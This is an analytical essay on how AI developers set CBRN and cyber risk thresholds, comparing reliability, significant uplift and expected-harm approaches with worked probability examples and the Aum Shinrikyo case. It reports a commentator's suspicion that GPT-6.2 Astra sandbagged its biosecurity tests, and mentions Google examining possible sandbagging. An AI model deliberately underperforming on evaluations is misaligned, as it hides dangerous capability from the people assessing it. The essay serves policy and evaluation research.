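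By November Anthropic was comparing Mythos 5.2 with Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. It asked expert teams to work on two scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare earths. The blogger thezvi quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model's work. It decided that Mythos 5.2 did not meet CB-2.

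The participants' opinions are weak evidence because none of them could see how they would have done without the model, and the graders' figures are also estimates. Still, saving 15 working days would be significant help by any ordinary standard. Anthropic could decline to apply CB-2 because that threshold requires more than significant help. The model must be able to replace scarce expertise, so that a well-funded team could complete a project that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic's threshold for novices leaves out reliability, but its threshold for expert teams is closer to Amazon's approach because both require the ability to complete the task. If the model's errors of judgement influenced Anthropic's decision, then reliability mattered even though the threshold does not mention it.

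OpenAI has applied its "High" level to a widening range of models. In July, its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three versions of GPT-5.6 as "High" in biology and chemistry, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. In November, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both met the threshold. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI has also begun preparing for a model that reaches "Critical" in biology, and is developing four scenarios to guide its analysis.

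The evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra was mixed. OpenAI's tests for the "High" level gave slightly lower results than before. An outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, while another, SecureBio, found improvements on some tests and declines on others. OpenAI also gave two experts in pandemic science a version of the model without the usual restrictions and asked them to look for dangerous ideas using simple, open-ended prompts. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that the experts found the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats.

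thezvi suspects that Astra noticed the tests and performed below its ability, a behaviour known as sandbagging. That is his interpretation, and the mixed scores could also reflect differences between the tests. If he is right, it is a serious problem for any threshold that depends on test results, and probably a worse one for a reliability requirement. A model that holds back on some attempts would look undependable even if it could help a novice whenever it chose to.

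### Is "significantly" any clearer?

Supporters of Amazon's approach can object that "significantly" is as vague as "reliably" and far easier to satisfy. A good chemistry tutor significantly helps students learn skills that a weapon-maker also needs, yet nobody proposes to restrict tutors. If ordinary teaching counts as significant help, every useful model has crossed the threshold, and developers will restrict science education for very little benefit.

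General education does not count toward the threshold, because the help must bring people closer to making or using a weapon, and for Anthropic the weapon must be capable of catastrophic damage. A tutor also has few students and can stop helping one whose questions become alarming, whereas a model without safeguards would answer thousands of strangers. The help must also exceed what people could get elsewhere, so a model only as useful as a tutor or textbook would provide little uplift.

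That last point depends on a baseline, and of the four companies in the table, only OpenAI states one. The objection therefore has some force against the wording used by Anthropic, Microsoft and Magic, although their evaluators may well use a baseline in practice. OpenAI compares its models with what was available in 2021. Public tools have improved greatly since then, so even a modest new model may provide a meaningful advantage over that baseline. OpenAI's decision to treat its cheapest GPT-5.6 model as "High" fits this pattern. The threshold still ensures that each model gets safeguards, but it no longer helps the company distinguish its more dangerous models from the rest.

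The charge of vagueness is harder to answer. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds offer "important flexibility" while understanding of these risks is still developing. Anthropic admits that it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to make the judgement. The EU Code requires signatories to define "measurable" risk tiers, which is hard to reconcile with a word that nobody has quantified.

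The November system cards illustrate the problem. Sequitur Research simulated a multi-week laboratory project and measured how much of it GPT-6.2 Astra could complete without guidance. Turner notes that OpenAI had no "indicative threshold" for a concerning result. thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2 but complains that the company has never explained what higher number would have changed it. He describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then deciding by "vibes".

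Defenders of "significantly" can reply that the two vague words lead to mistakes at different stages. When evaluators disagree about whether help is significant, the model may be helping a few people make limited progress, but by the time they disagree about whether success is reliable, some non-experts are already succeeding. If a company is going to misjudge, it is safer to do so at the earlier stage.

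This reply depends on the company resolving doubtful cases in good faith. A company under pressure to release a product can decide that help is not yet significant as easily as it can decide that success is not yet reliable. It can also change the threshold. In 2025 Anthropic's threshold for more capable attackers referred to a model that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May 2026, to "better track the threat model of concern", two weeks before it published its conclusion that Mythos 5 had not crossed that threshold. The revision may have been an improvement, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists it openly among the changes to the policy, but outsiders have little way of knowing whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the threshold as previously worded.

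### Warning levels below the threshold

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it acknowledged that a model can spend a long time in a "zone of ambiguity", where it is neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous. The company's decision to protect against novel weapons when it released Mythos 5 fell within that zone, and no rule required the company to make it.

One proposal would keep the existing thresholds as red lines and add warning levels below them. Each level would mark the removal of a bottleneck, an obstacle that currently stops people from making or using a weapon. Developers would decide in advance what result would count as removing the bottleneck and which safeguards would follow. A warning level would therefore have stronger consequences than an alert threshold, which is a test result that only prompts closer assessment.

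The Frontier Model Forum already recommends "bottleneck assessments", which test whether a model does significantly better than other resources at particular tasks, such as judging scientific ideas at an expert level, troubleshooting protocols and carrying out biological research without supervision. The Forum treats the results as indicators for experts to weigh together and does not tie any single result to an automatic response. The proposal would tie results to automatic responses, using measures such as the time people need to complete a task or the number of errors an expert has to correct.

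Anthropic could have applied such a threshold to its exercise with expert teams by announcing beforehand that a saving of more than ten working days would trigger a particular set of controls. Opus 5.5, at 8.4 days, would have stayed below the threshold, and Mythos 5.2, at 15, would have crossed it. The company could still have concluded that Mythos 5.2 did not meet CB-2, but the threshold would already have been public, and the company would have had to explain any decision not to apply the controls.

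Anthropic has used a simple trigger of this kind in another area. By early 2026 it was struggling to rule out that its models could automate the work of a junior AI researcher, and its assessments had become more subjective than it wanted. It had already committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It produced one for Opus 4.6 even though it had determined that the model was below the threshold. The trigger did not measure danger very precisely, but Anthropic could apply it without first settling whether a model could do a junior researcher's work.

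Warning levels for weapons would be harder to design. Removing one bottleneck may make little difference if another still stops almost everyone, so a developer could impose controls without reducing risk much. A figure such as ten working days also depends on the task and on the people who attempt it, and a company could choose an easy number or an undemanding study. The levels also would not help with a model that deliberately performed badly in tests, since it could stay below a low level as well as a high one.

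Developers must also decide how far below the red line a warning should come. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a safety margin based on a sixfold increase in scale, so that the company would notice danger before a larger model reached it. Anthropic later reported that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It relied instead on observation and rough predictions, reasoning that capabilities were improving fairly smoothly at the time.

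## The case for counting reliability within expected harm

Google DeepMind bases its threshold for CBRN weapons on the harm a model could be expected to add across everyone who might misuse it. A model can reach the threshold despite a low success rate if enough people would try to misuse it or the damage would be great enough.

### Google's threshold and the tier below it

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold, or "critical capability level", when the help it gives to people with low to medium resources would lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale" in reference scenarios, which are possible attacks that Google has identified in advance. Google compares the harm with what would happen without generative AI, so its baseline, unlike Amazon's, doesn't rise when competitors release better models.

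Google's threshold used to resemble those of most other developers. In August 2025, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), a model had to "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" with scientific protocols that also have peaceful uses, and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties, to reach it. The following month, Google included medium-resourced actors, which made the threshold easier to reach. It also replaced ability with expected harm, which makes the threshold harder to reach if few people are likely to attempt an attack and easier if many are.

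In version 3.1 of the framework, released in April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower "tracked capability level". A model reaches it when its help creates a "material risk" of CBRN attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. Google promises safeguards at both levels, in proportion to the risk. At the higher level it also requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

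"At severe scale" could refer to the total harm or to the harm from each attack. A thousand attacks that each killed one person would cause as many deaths as one attack that killed a thousand. Google defines the lower level by the size of the attacks, which suggests that the higher level also refers to the harm from each attack. If so, a model that very reliably helped people carry out small attacks would reach only the lower level.

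In the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) welcomes the new version's lower tier but objects that Google does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. The researcher treats severity as the only difference between the two CBRN levels, but the levels also differ in how they treat probability. "Material risk" implies that an attack must have some minimum probability, whereas expected harm can be large even when an attack is very unlikely, if it would kill enough people.

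### How the three factors combine

Google publishes no formula, but in its simplest form expected harm is:

expected harm = N × p × H

Expected harm is N × p × H, where N is the number of attempts, p is the probability that each succeeds, and H is the average harm from a success. Reliability is p, and it has no cut-off of its own. If ten people each make one attempt with a 90% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 9. If 1,000 people each make one attempt with a 1% chance, it is 10. When each success does the same harm, the second group's expected harm is slightly higher, even though about 99 in 100 of its members would fail.

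Google counts only the additional harm, which is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. The table uses invented success rates for the same two groups.

| Group | Attempts | Success rate without the model | Success rate with the model | Expected successes with the model | Additional successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 10 | 80% | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| Unskilled | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 9 |

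Nine-tenths of the additional successes come from people whom nobody would call reliable. A company that required dependable success would overlook these people. One that looked for significant help would probably notice the tenfold increase in their success rate, but it might respond the same way if there were only five of them.

The model can also change the other two factors. Defenders of Amazon's wording can argue that attackers avoid methods that rarely work. If they are right, a more reliable model raises N as well as p. If increasing the success rate from 1% to 10% also persuaded twice as many people to try, the expected number of successes would be 20 times higher. Help that only saves time can also matter, because someone who finishes each attempt in half the time can make twice as many.

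Expected harm also lets evaluators count a danger they have not proved. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that a model is useless to attackers and a 10% chance that it gives each attempt a 5% chance of success. The average success rate is then 0.5%, so 1,000 attempts would produce five expected successes. Evaluators can use this estimate before they know which possibility is true, which partly avoids the problem of proof coming too late.

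The number of attempts depends on who can use the model. Google DeepMind accepts that a small private release may pose much less risk than a public one, and it considers how often people have tried to misuse similar models. It could therefore be acceptable to release a model to a few approved laboratories but not to everyone else.

This flexibility is hard to reconcile with a capability level, which Google defines as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm. The number of people who want a weapon is not a capability of the model. If more groups began looking for one, an unchanged model could cross the threshold. Reclassifying the model would be a sensible response to the growing risk, but no test of the model would reveal the change.

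Google may consider what competitors' public models can do again after its own model reaches the threshold, when it decides whether safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. Two companies with equally dangerous models could each use the other's release to justify their own.

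### From Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to Gemini 4 Argon

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is a reasoning model that explores several hypotheses at once. Google tested it under the older wording before releasing it in August 2025. Eight internal and seven external experts used the model to work through attack scenarios. They estimated how much it would increase a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save the attacker.

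Google DeepMind did not publish the experts' figures. It reported that they gave different estimates of an attacker's chances without the model but thought the model provided substantial uplift over web search in some parts of the process. Google decided, largely on this evidence, that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold. It could not rule out that the model had also reached the capability threshold, so it added safeguards before release.

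Google considered consistency even though its threshold did not mention it. On open-ended questions, Deep Think "did not consistently or completely enable progress" through all the most difficult stages. Outside testers found that its answers varied and occasionally contained mistakes that only an expert would notice. The testers had previously found that Gemini models often lacked the "consistent and verified details" that a low-resourced attacker would need. Google linked that need to its threshold, which suggests that it treated some degree of reliability as part of significant assistance.

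Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) reversed part of this assessment. Google wrote that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think did not meet the capability threshold, but it did not describe the analysis or say whether it had used the old or new wording. Google also found that the newer Gemini 3 Pro had not reached even the alert threshold under its revised method, which it considered "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

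Gemini 3 Pro was not obviously less capable than Deep Think. It did notably better on one part of LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, and its score on the Virology Capabilities Test showed no statistically significant change. The old alert threshold may have been too sensitive, or the new one may be too lax, and the published results fit both explanations.

There is some evidence that Google was not simply making its rules easier to satisfy. Gemini 3 Pro still reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks under the revised method, and the company kept its CBRN safeguards in place as a precaution. Google also had new evidence, including preliminary results from a laboratory trial in which novices used language models, among them an earlier Gemini model.

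Google's conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro depended heavily on how often the model was useful. Its information was accurate and "occasionally actionable", but the model "generally fails" to provide instructions that are new or complete enough to make low- to medium-resourced attackers much more capable. Neither phrase comes with a number. A model that gave an actionable answer once in 20 tries and one that did so once in three could both be called occasionally actionable, although the second would be almost seven times as likely to help on each try.

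The model also helped some users more than others. Google DeepMind reports that outside testers of chemical and biological risks found it might save time for people with technical training but was of minimal and sometimes negative use to people with less training. The effect on expected harm therefore depends on how many people of each kind would attempt an attack. Google judged that the time savings were not enough to add expected harm at severe scale, but did not explain whether it had allowed for the extra attempts that faster work makes possible.

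As of July 2026, Google had not found that any of its models had reached the threshold, according to Helen King, its vice president of responsibility, in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). In the October assessment of Gemini 4 Argon, however, Google said it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the CBRN threshold for biological information risks, as quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google added safeguards in response to this and other capability increases.

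Google could not rule out that Deep Think had already *reached* the threshold. The wording for Argon is weaker, though it is hard to know by how much because "approaching" has no obvious lower limit. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model separately against the CBRN capability threshold and the new lower tier. It also devotes a section to possible sandbagging on the CBRN tests, which would make the estimate of expected harm too low.

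### A risk model with published numbers

A quantitative risk model makes the assumptions behind an estimate of expected harm explicit. For example, the GovAI report *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* converts capability test results into risk estimates. It uses a simple model based on historical cases, expert judgement and reference class forecasting, which estimates the chance of an event from how often similar events have happened.

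The report considers AI systems that raise the share of STEM graduates with bachelor's degrees who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and that enable these graduates to design worrying plans for an attack. Under these assumptions, the annual probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report equates this increase to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

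A reader can work out from these figures that the model assumes an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, since a rise in probability of 0.85 percentage points leads to 12,000 additional deaths a year. Someone who thought 140,000 was more realistic could keep the rest of the model and get 1,200 deaths a year. A reader can't adjust Google's conclusion that Gemini 3 Pro would not add expected harm at severe scale in this way.

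The result is also a good argument against a strict reliability requirement. If almost none of the graduates could have made such a pathogen before, about nine in ten still could not with the AI's help. An evaluator could reasonably call that help unreliable, but in this model it contributes to thousands of expected deaths a year.

However, the estimate is conditional and does not show that any existing system provides this much help. The author acknowledges that experts disagree about how seriously to take biological attacks, particularly by lone attackers. If very few capable people would attempt such an attack, even a large increase in the number of capable people would add little harm.

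### Guesses that outsiders cannot check

Google says its estimates of harm from CBRN scenarios are "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical evidence. It had more evidence for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years, and experts estimated the cost of each phase and how much of that phase AI could automate. For CBRN weapons, it drew on published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement. It used the resulting estimates mainly to decide which scenarios mattered most and to roughly gauge the possible harm.

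Multiplying uncertain estimates gives a much more uncertain result. Suppose the number of attempts could range from 10 to 1,000, the success rate from 0.1% to 10%, and the deaths per success from 1,000 to 100,000. Expected deaths could then range from ten to ten million. If the errors are independent, the extremes are unlikely to occur together. If each estimate also follows a lognormal distribution, the plausible range for the product is about 2,900-fold instead of a millionfold. But even this range could include both a risk a company would accept and one it would find intolerable.

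Google does not publish the numbers behind its CBRN determinations, and it withheld details of Deep Think's threat models to prevent misuse. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google considers the risk acceptable and the capability threshold still distant, Google's response may include "updating the alert threshold". It can also tighten alert thresholds when progress is faster than expected. These changes are reasonable if the original threshold was a poor guide, but outsiders cannot tell whether Google relaxed a threshold to correct it or because doing so was convenient.

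The people who check these decisions mostly work for Google. The GovAI commentary on the framework points out that Google does not explain when it would consult outside experts, what information they would receive or who inside the company can block a release. thezvi also worries about the broad, judgement-based assessments that all the leading developers increasingly use. He thinks such assessments work in a company that takes safety seriously but fail completely in one that only wants to look safe. He has found the companies' practical decisions reasonable so far.

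Google's defenders can reply that every threshold depends on the same guesses. If T is the greatest additional harm that a company is willing to accept, and the model changes only the success rate, the company should act when:

p₁ − p₀ > T / (N × H)

Here p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with the model. Suppose a company would accept no more than one additional successful attack every ten years. With five attempts a year, the success rate could rise by up to two percentage points before the company had to act. With 1,000 attempts a year, the limit would be 0.01 percentage points. A company that chooses a fixed level of reliability or uplift therefore implicitly makes an assumption about attempts and harm.

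This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that Amazon or Anthropic has avoided the guesswork. It doesn't fully answer the complaint about accountability, because tests of a model mainly measure the success rate. Suppose a study found that a model raised novices' chance of success from 1% to 3%. A company that had promised to act on significant uplift would have to act or explain why a tripling was not significant. A company using expected harm could accept the result but assume that hardly anyone would try, and no experiment on the model could disprove that assumption.

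Google has a good reason to keep some of its analysis secret, since describing the hardest stages of an attack could help an attacker. That reason applies less strongly to its overall assumptions. GovAI published estimates of probability and deaths, and California's law gives figures for the deaths and damage that count as catastrophic. Google could disclose how many deaths it considers severe and roughly how many attempts it assumes. It could also apply both its old and its revised method to Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro and publish all four results, which would show whether the alert disappeared because of the model or the method.

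## Whether one success is enough

Success rates matter even though an attacker needs only one success to cause harm, whether or not they could repeat it. The attacker can't choose which attempt will work and can only keep trying. The value of another try depends on what the attacker loses in a failure and how much the failure reveals. Under some conditions, a model that is often wrong can make eventual success very likely, while under others, a model that succeeded once in a test would almost never lead to a weapon.

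### The chance of completing every step

Making and using a weapon involves planning, acquisition, production and delivery, and each of these may contain several steps. Suppose there are eight steps in all, and a novice using a model has a 90% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all eight is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If the chance of completing each step is 70%, the chance of completing all eight is 0.7⁸, or about 6%.

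Now suppose the novice can try each step up to three times. If every failure is obvious, the chance of completing a step is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, and the chance of completing all eight rises to about 80%, even though the model's advice is no better than before. If failures go unnoticed, the novice has no reason to repeat a step and carries a faulty result into the next one, so the chance stays at 6%.

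Sometimes the novice discovers a failure only at the end and has to start again without knowing which step went wrong. Three complete attempts would then give about a 16% chance of at least one success. Reaching 80% would take about 27 attempts, or 216 steps, compared with at most 24 steps when each failure shows immediately.

A long chain also magnifies differences between people. If half of all novices have a 90% chance at each step and the other half have a 50% chance, the average is still 70%. But about 22% would complete the chain without any retries, compared with 6% if everyone had a 70% chance, and nearly all of those who succeeded would come from the more capable half. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in its model of biological risk by estimating each stage separately for each level of attacker. A team that has passed one difficult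 stage probably has skills that will help with the next.

Anterola and colleagues also point out that some stages have several possible routes, any of which would be enough. If a stage has n routes, the chance of getting through it is:

P(stage) = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

Here each r is the chance that one route works. If three independent routes each have a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 66%, the same as for three independent tries at a single 30% route. An evaluator who considers only one route will therefore underestimate the risk. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how many of the routes to a biological weapon are real substitutes, and that the answer may depend on the attacker.

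The number of steps also affects who is likely to succeed. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked whether the many people with few resources or the few with great resources pose the larger biological risk. They assumed that powerful actors are rare but more likely to pass each step. According to the abstract, a powerful actor is the likely perpetrator of an attack when the chain of steps is long, but weaker actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number of necessary steps falls.

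Suppose, as a simplified example, that a strong group has a 95% chance of completing each step, a weak one has a 50% chance, and there are 50 weak groups for every strong one. Over eight steps, the strong group succeeds 66% of the time and each weak group 0.4%, so the strong group accounts for most of the expected successes. Over three steps, the figures are 86% and 12.5%, and the 50 weak groups together account for about seven times as many expected successes as the strong one. Help that removes steps can therefore make unreliable attackers the main danger, even though most of them still fail.

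*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) uses Sandberg and Nelson's result to answer researchers who think a biological tool matters only if it changes the chain by itself. The paper argues that ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins, could make four of seven steps easier, although it describes this assessment as subjective. The arithmetic supports the general point. If four stages have success rates of 50%, 10%, 10% and 30%, the whole chain succeeds 0.15% of the time. Making the first stage certain to succeed would double that to 0.3%, while raising all four rates by half would increase it about fivefold, to 0.76%.

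One very hard step can change these conclusions. Montague (2023) notes that Sandberg and Nelson themselves recognised that their conclusion about which actors pose the greatest threat might not hold if one step were much harder than the others. Someone with a 70% chance at each of seven steps and a one-in-a-million chance at the eighth is not dangerous, and a model that improves their chances at the first seven changes very little.

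### When another try helps

The rise from 6% to 80% depends on generous assumptions. The table shows what happens to the eight-step chain when each one fails on its own. Except where noted, the novice has a 70% chance of success on the first try at each step and can make up to three tries.

| Conditions | Chance of completing all eight steps |
|---|---|
| One try at each step | 6% |
| Three tries, every failure obvious | 80% |
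| Failures obvious at seven steps and hidden at one | 58% |
| The novice notices half of the failures at every step | 21% |
| Each try carries a 5% chance that the police end the project | 46% |
| At each step, a 10% chance that the model's advice is wrong every time | 39% |

A single step with hidden failures lowers the chance of success from 80% to 58%, because the novice gets only one useful try at that step. A model that can examine a description or photograph of a result might recognise a failure that the novice would miss, even if its instructions were no better than a textbook's. An evaluator who scores only the instructions will overlook this ability.

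An attacker also needs enough time and materials to try again, but may not need many spare tries. Suppose the novice has enough materials for ten tries and can use the two spare ones at any step. The chance of completing all eight steps is then about 38%, and with four spare tries it is about 72%. These figures overstate the attacker's chances, because materials for one step are rarely useful at another. Even so, a modest reserve of money and supplies can probably make up for a lot of unreliable advice.

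In the table, a 5% risk of being caught on each try cuts the chance of success from 80% to 46%, which is still far higher than the chance without retries. Making failed attempts more visible to the authorities can therefore reduce risk without changing the model, if the authorities act on what they learn.

People may also improve with practice, which the table doesn't account for. Someone who understands why a first try failed may have a better than 70% chance of succeeding on the second. Tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing, comes partly from learning from such failures. But a person can repeat a misunderstanding indefinitely, especially if the results are hard to interpret.

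In the last row of the table, errors are not random. At each step there is a 10% chance that the model's advice is wrong every time, and otherwise each try succeeds 78% of the time. The success rate on the first try is still 70%, but three tries raise the chance of completing the chain only to 39%, and unlimited tries cannot raise it above 43%.

### When a model repeats its mistakes

It therefore matters whether a model's errors are mostly random or mostly systematic, and research findings on this are mixed. None of the studies below tested weapons tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about how a novice would fare.

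In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided models' errors into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which changes between runs. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family science questions, programming problems and other tasks, usually at least 30 times each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. This suggests that another try could often fix a failure on a long task.

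Hägele and colleagues also averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini to the same question. Variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change. They add that this kind of correction is often impractical when a model acts in the world, because mistakes there usually cannot be undone. A novice who asks for 32 answers in an afternoon may be able to act on only one.

There is also good evidence that models repeat their mistakes. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), six models had to follow paths through an image and report a sequence of eight colours. Across three runs, each model mostly failed on the same images. When two runs failed on the same image, they gave the same wrong sequence between 42% and 74% of the time, depending on the model. Chance alone would almost never produce this much agreement, because there are so many possible sequences.

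Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, found a similar pattern on difficult multiple-choice questions. They asked models each question 20 times and looked at cases where the most common answer was wrong. The wrong answers often converged on a single option, more often with larger models and reasoning models. More reasoning did not reliably help. When a model's immediate answer was wrong, it gave the same wrong answer after full reasoning in 26% to 62% of cases, depending on the model and test.

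Shen and Yao's result matters most to someone who cannot check the answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 48% of the time. A novice who asks repeatedly and trusts the most common reply will become more confident in the wrong answer, but one who can test each reply has about a 78% chance of finding the right answer within three tries. How useful the model is therefore depends on whether the user can recognise success.

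*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) derives a similar asymmetry. If a system is right more than half the time, taking more samples makes its most common answer very likely to be correct. If it is systematically wrong, more samples only increase confidence in the error.

Asking the model to check its own work may not solve the problem. Shen and Yao had the model Qwen3-8B choose between an answer from partway through its reasoning and its final answer when the two differed. It chose the final answer more than 95% of the time. On questions where only the earlier answer was right, it never chose that answer on one test and chose it 6.7% of the time on another. Qwen3-8B is a small model, and newer ones may judge their own answers better, but the experiment shows that a model's confidence can't replace a visible result.

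A novice could ask a different model, but this would be a partly independent try at best, because different models often share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more when the models are individually accurate or come from the same developer. On 568 forecasting questions in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three developers' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

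When Shen and Yao's base model was split between two answers, they had three other models solve the question without seeing either answer. This improved accuracy in 12 of 14 comparisons, and in one case raised it from 59% to 66%. Some of the other models were much larger than the base model, which may explain part of the gain.

An error at one step can also affect later steps. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) explains that in a long task, each action an AI system takes sets the conditions for the next, so an early variation can change the whole course of the work. An evaluator who tests each step from a clean start will miss failures that begin with an unnoticed mistake at an earlier step. Multiplying the separate success rates would then overstate the chance of completing the task.

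### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Retries are often useful in cyberattacks because a failed attempt to break into a computer usually ends within minutes and with a clear result, whereas biological work can take weeks and end in an ambiguous one.

Suppose that a complete attempt has a 10% chance of success in either field, and that attempts are independent. After 22 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 90%. Those attempts take less than a day if each lasts an hour, but five and a half years if each lasts three months, and the attacker must stay funded, undetected and motivated throughout.

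In cyber operations, a single success in a test can be a serious warning. Anterola and colleagues propose that developers strengthen safeguards once a model's rate of completing a full simulated attack on a corporate network is distinguishable from zero. They would fix the number of trials and the computing budget in advance and act when the lower end of the rate's confidence interval is above zero. They want to avoid a decision that depends on one lucky run, but the lower end of the interval they specify is above zero whenever there is at least one success, so in practice their rule would treat one success as enough.

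I think treating one success as enough is defensible for cyberattacks, because an attacker could repeat whatever the evaluators did. Anterola and colleagues report that success in cyberattack tests keeps rising as models get more computing power, with no sign yet of levelling off. A model that succeeds once in ten trials on the evaluators' budget might do considerably better for a criminal who spends more.

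Anterola and colleagues could not set a similar trigger for biological weapons. In their view, researchers can check estimates of cyber risk against incident records and repeated simulations, but have nothing to check estimates of biological risk against because sophisticated biological attacks are so rare. They would prefer a rule based on how much a model improves the chance of success at the stages where physical obstacles and tacit knowledge are the main barriers. It might apply, for example, when the overall chance of success at least doubled in the top tenth of simulated scenarios. No one has yet produced the estimates this rule requires.

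In an interview with her employer, the research organisation RAND, biosecurity specialist Steph Guerra described her team's tests of openly available models. She said that getting information from a model is "one small step" on a long path, and that the risk is very hard to test from end to end. One correct answer about biology is therefore much weaker evidence about the chance of an attack than one completed simulated intrusion.

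This difference between cyber and biological work has exceptions. A failed intrusion may alert the target, whose staff can fix the weakness and watch for another attempt. Some cyber operations, such as an attack timed to coincide with a military strike, allow only one try. In biological work, plans are as easy to redo as software, though a bad plan may look convincing until someone tries to carry it out. Anterola and colleagues also warn that laboratory automation and AI design tools are weakening the practical barriers. If automated equipment made biological experiments cheaper to repeat and easier to interpret, retries would become more useful, and evidence that looks reassuring today would become less reassuring.

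A developer that requires the same success rate per attempt for cyberattacks and biological projects will treat very different dangers as equal. Suppose the developer wants to act when an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in a year. If a cyberattack takes an hour to attempt, a 1% success rate would be enough, because the attacker would reach an even chance in about three days. If a biological project allows four attempts a year, the rate would have to be about 16%. Both figures assume that errors are random and that nobody stops the attacker.

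The company could still use one standard for both if it stated the chance of success within a given time and budget instead of the chance per attempt. It would then have to estimate how many tries an attacker could make, how easily they would notice a failure and how often errors would repeat. This is more work than counting successes, but a success rate on its own already depends on unstated assumptions about all of these. Google could also use the same standard in its estimate of expected harm.

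This reasoning gives some support to Amazon's decision to require reliability for CBRN weapons but not for cyberattacks. Meta's decision to keep reliability language only for cyberattacks is harder to justify, although the company interprets that language loosely. Neither company distinguishes chemical from biological weapons in this respect, but the best-documented case of a group that pursued both suggests that they should.

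### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult that grew out of a yoga school in the 1980s and came to believe that it should hasten the end of the world. It is the main historical example of a wealthy private group that kept trying to make these weapons. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, cites one leader's estimate that the cult was worth about $1.5 billion in 1995. The cult recruited scientists and engineers, though most were young and inexperienced.

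*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) examines how the cult developed its weapons. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, says in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that it drew on interviews with leading members, including some on death row. The head of the biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. The cult spent millions of dollars on its unconventional weapons programmes.

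The biological programme nevertheless appears to have failed completely. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* counts ten failed attempts to use biological agents in a city. Olson found no reports of injuries from any of them, though he says doctors might have missed some cases or blamed them on something else.

Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that the cult never acquired a suitable agent. It went on to produce large quantities of material without evidence that the earlier stage had succeeded. In the eight-step chain, this was an undetected failure at an earlier step, which no amount of work on the later steps could have corrected.

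The failure was partly visible, because members who were accidentally exposed to the material did not become ill. But the cult could not tell from this which step was at fault, and the causes are still partly unclear. Bleek calls the failure overdetermined: if the cult had solved its first problem, it would probably have failed at production, and if it had solved that, its methods of delivery would probably have harmed few people. The same weaknesses affected all ten attempts, so they were not independent chances of success.

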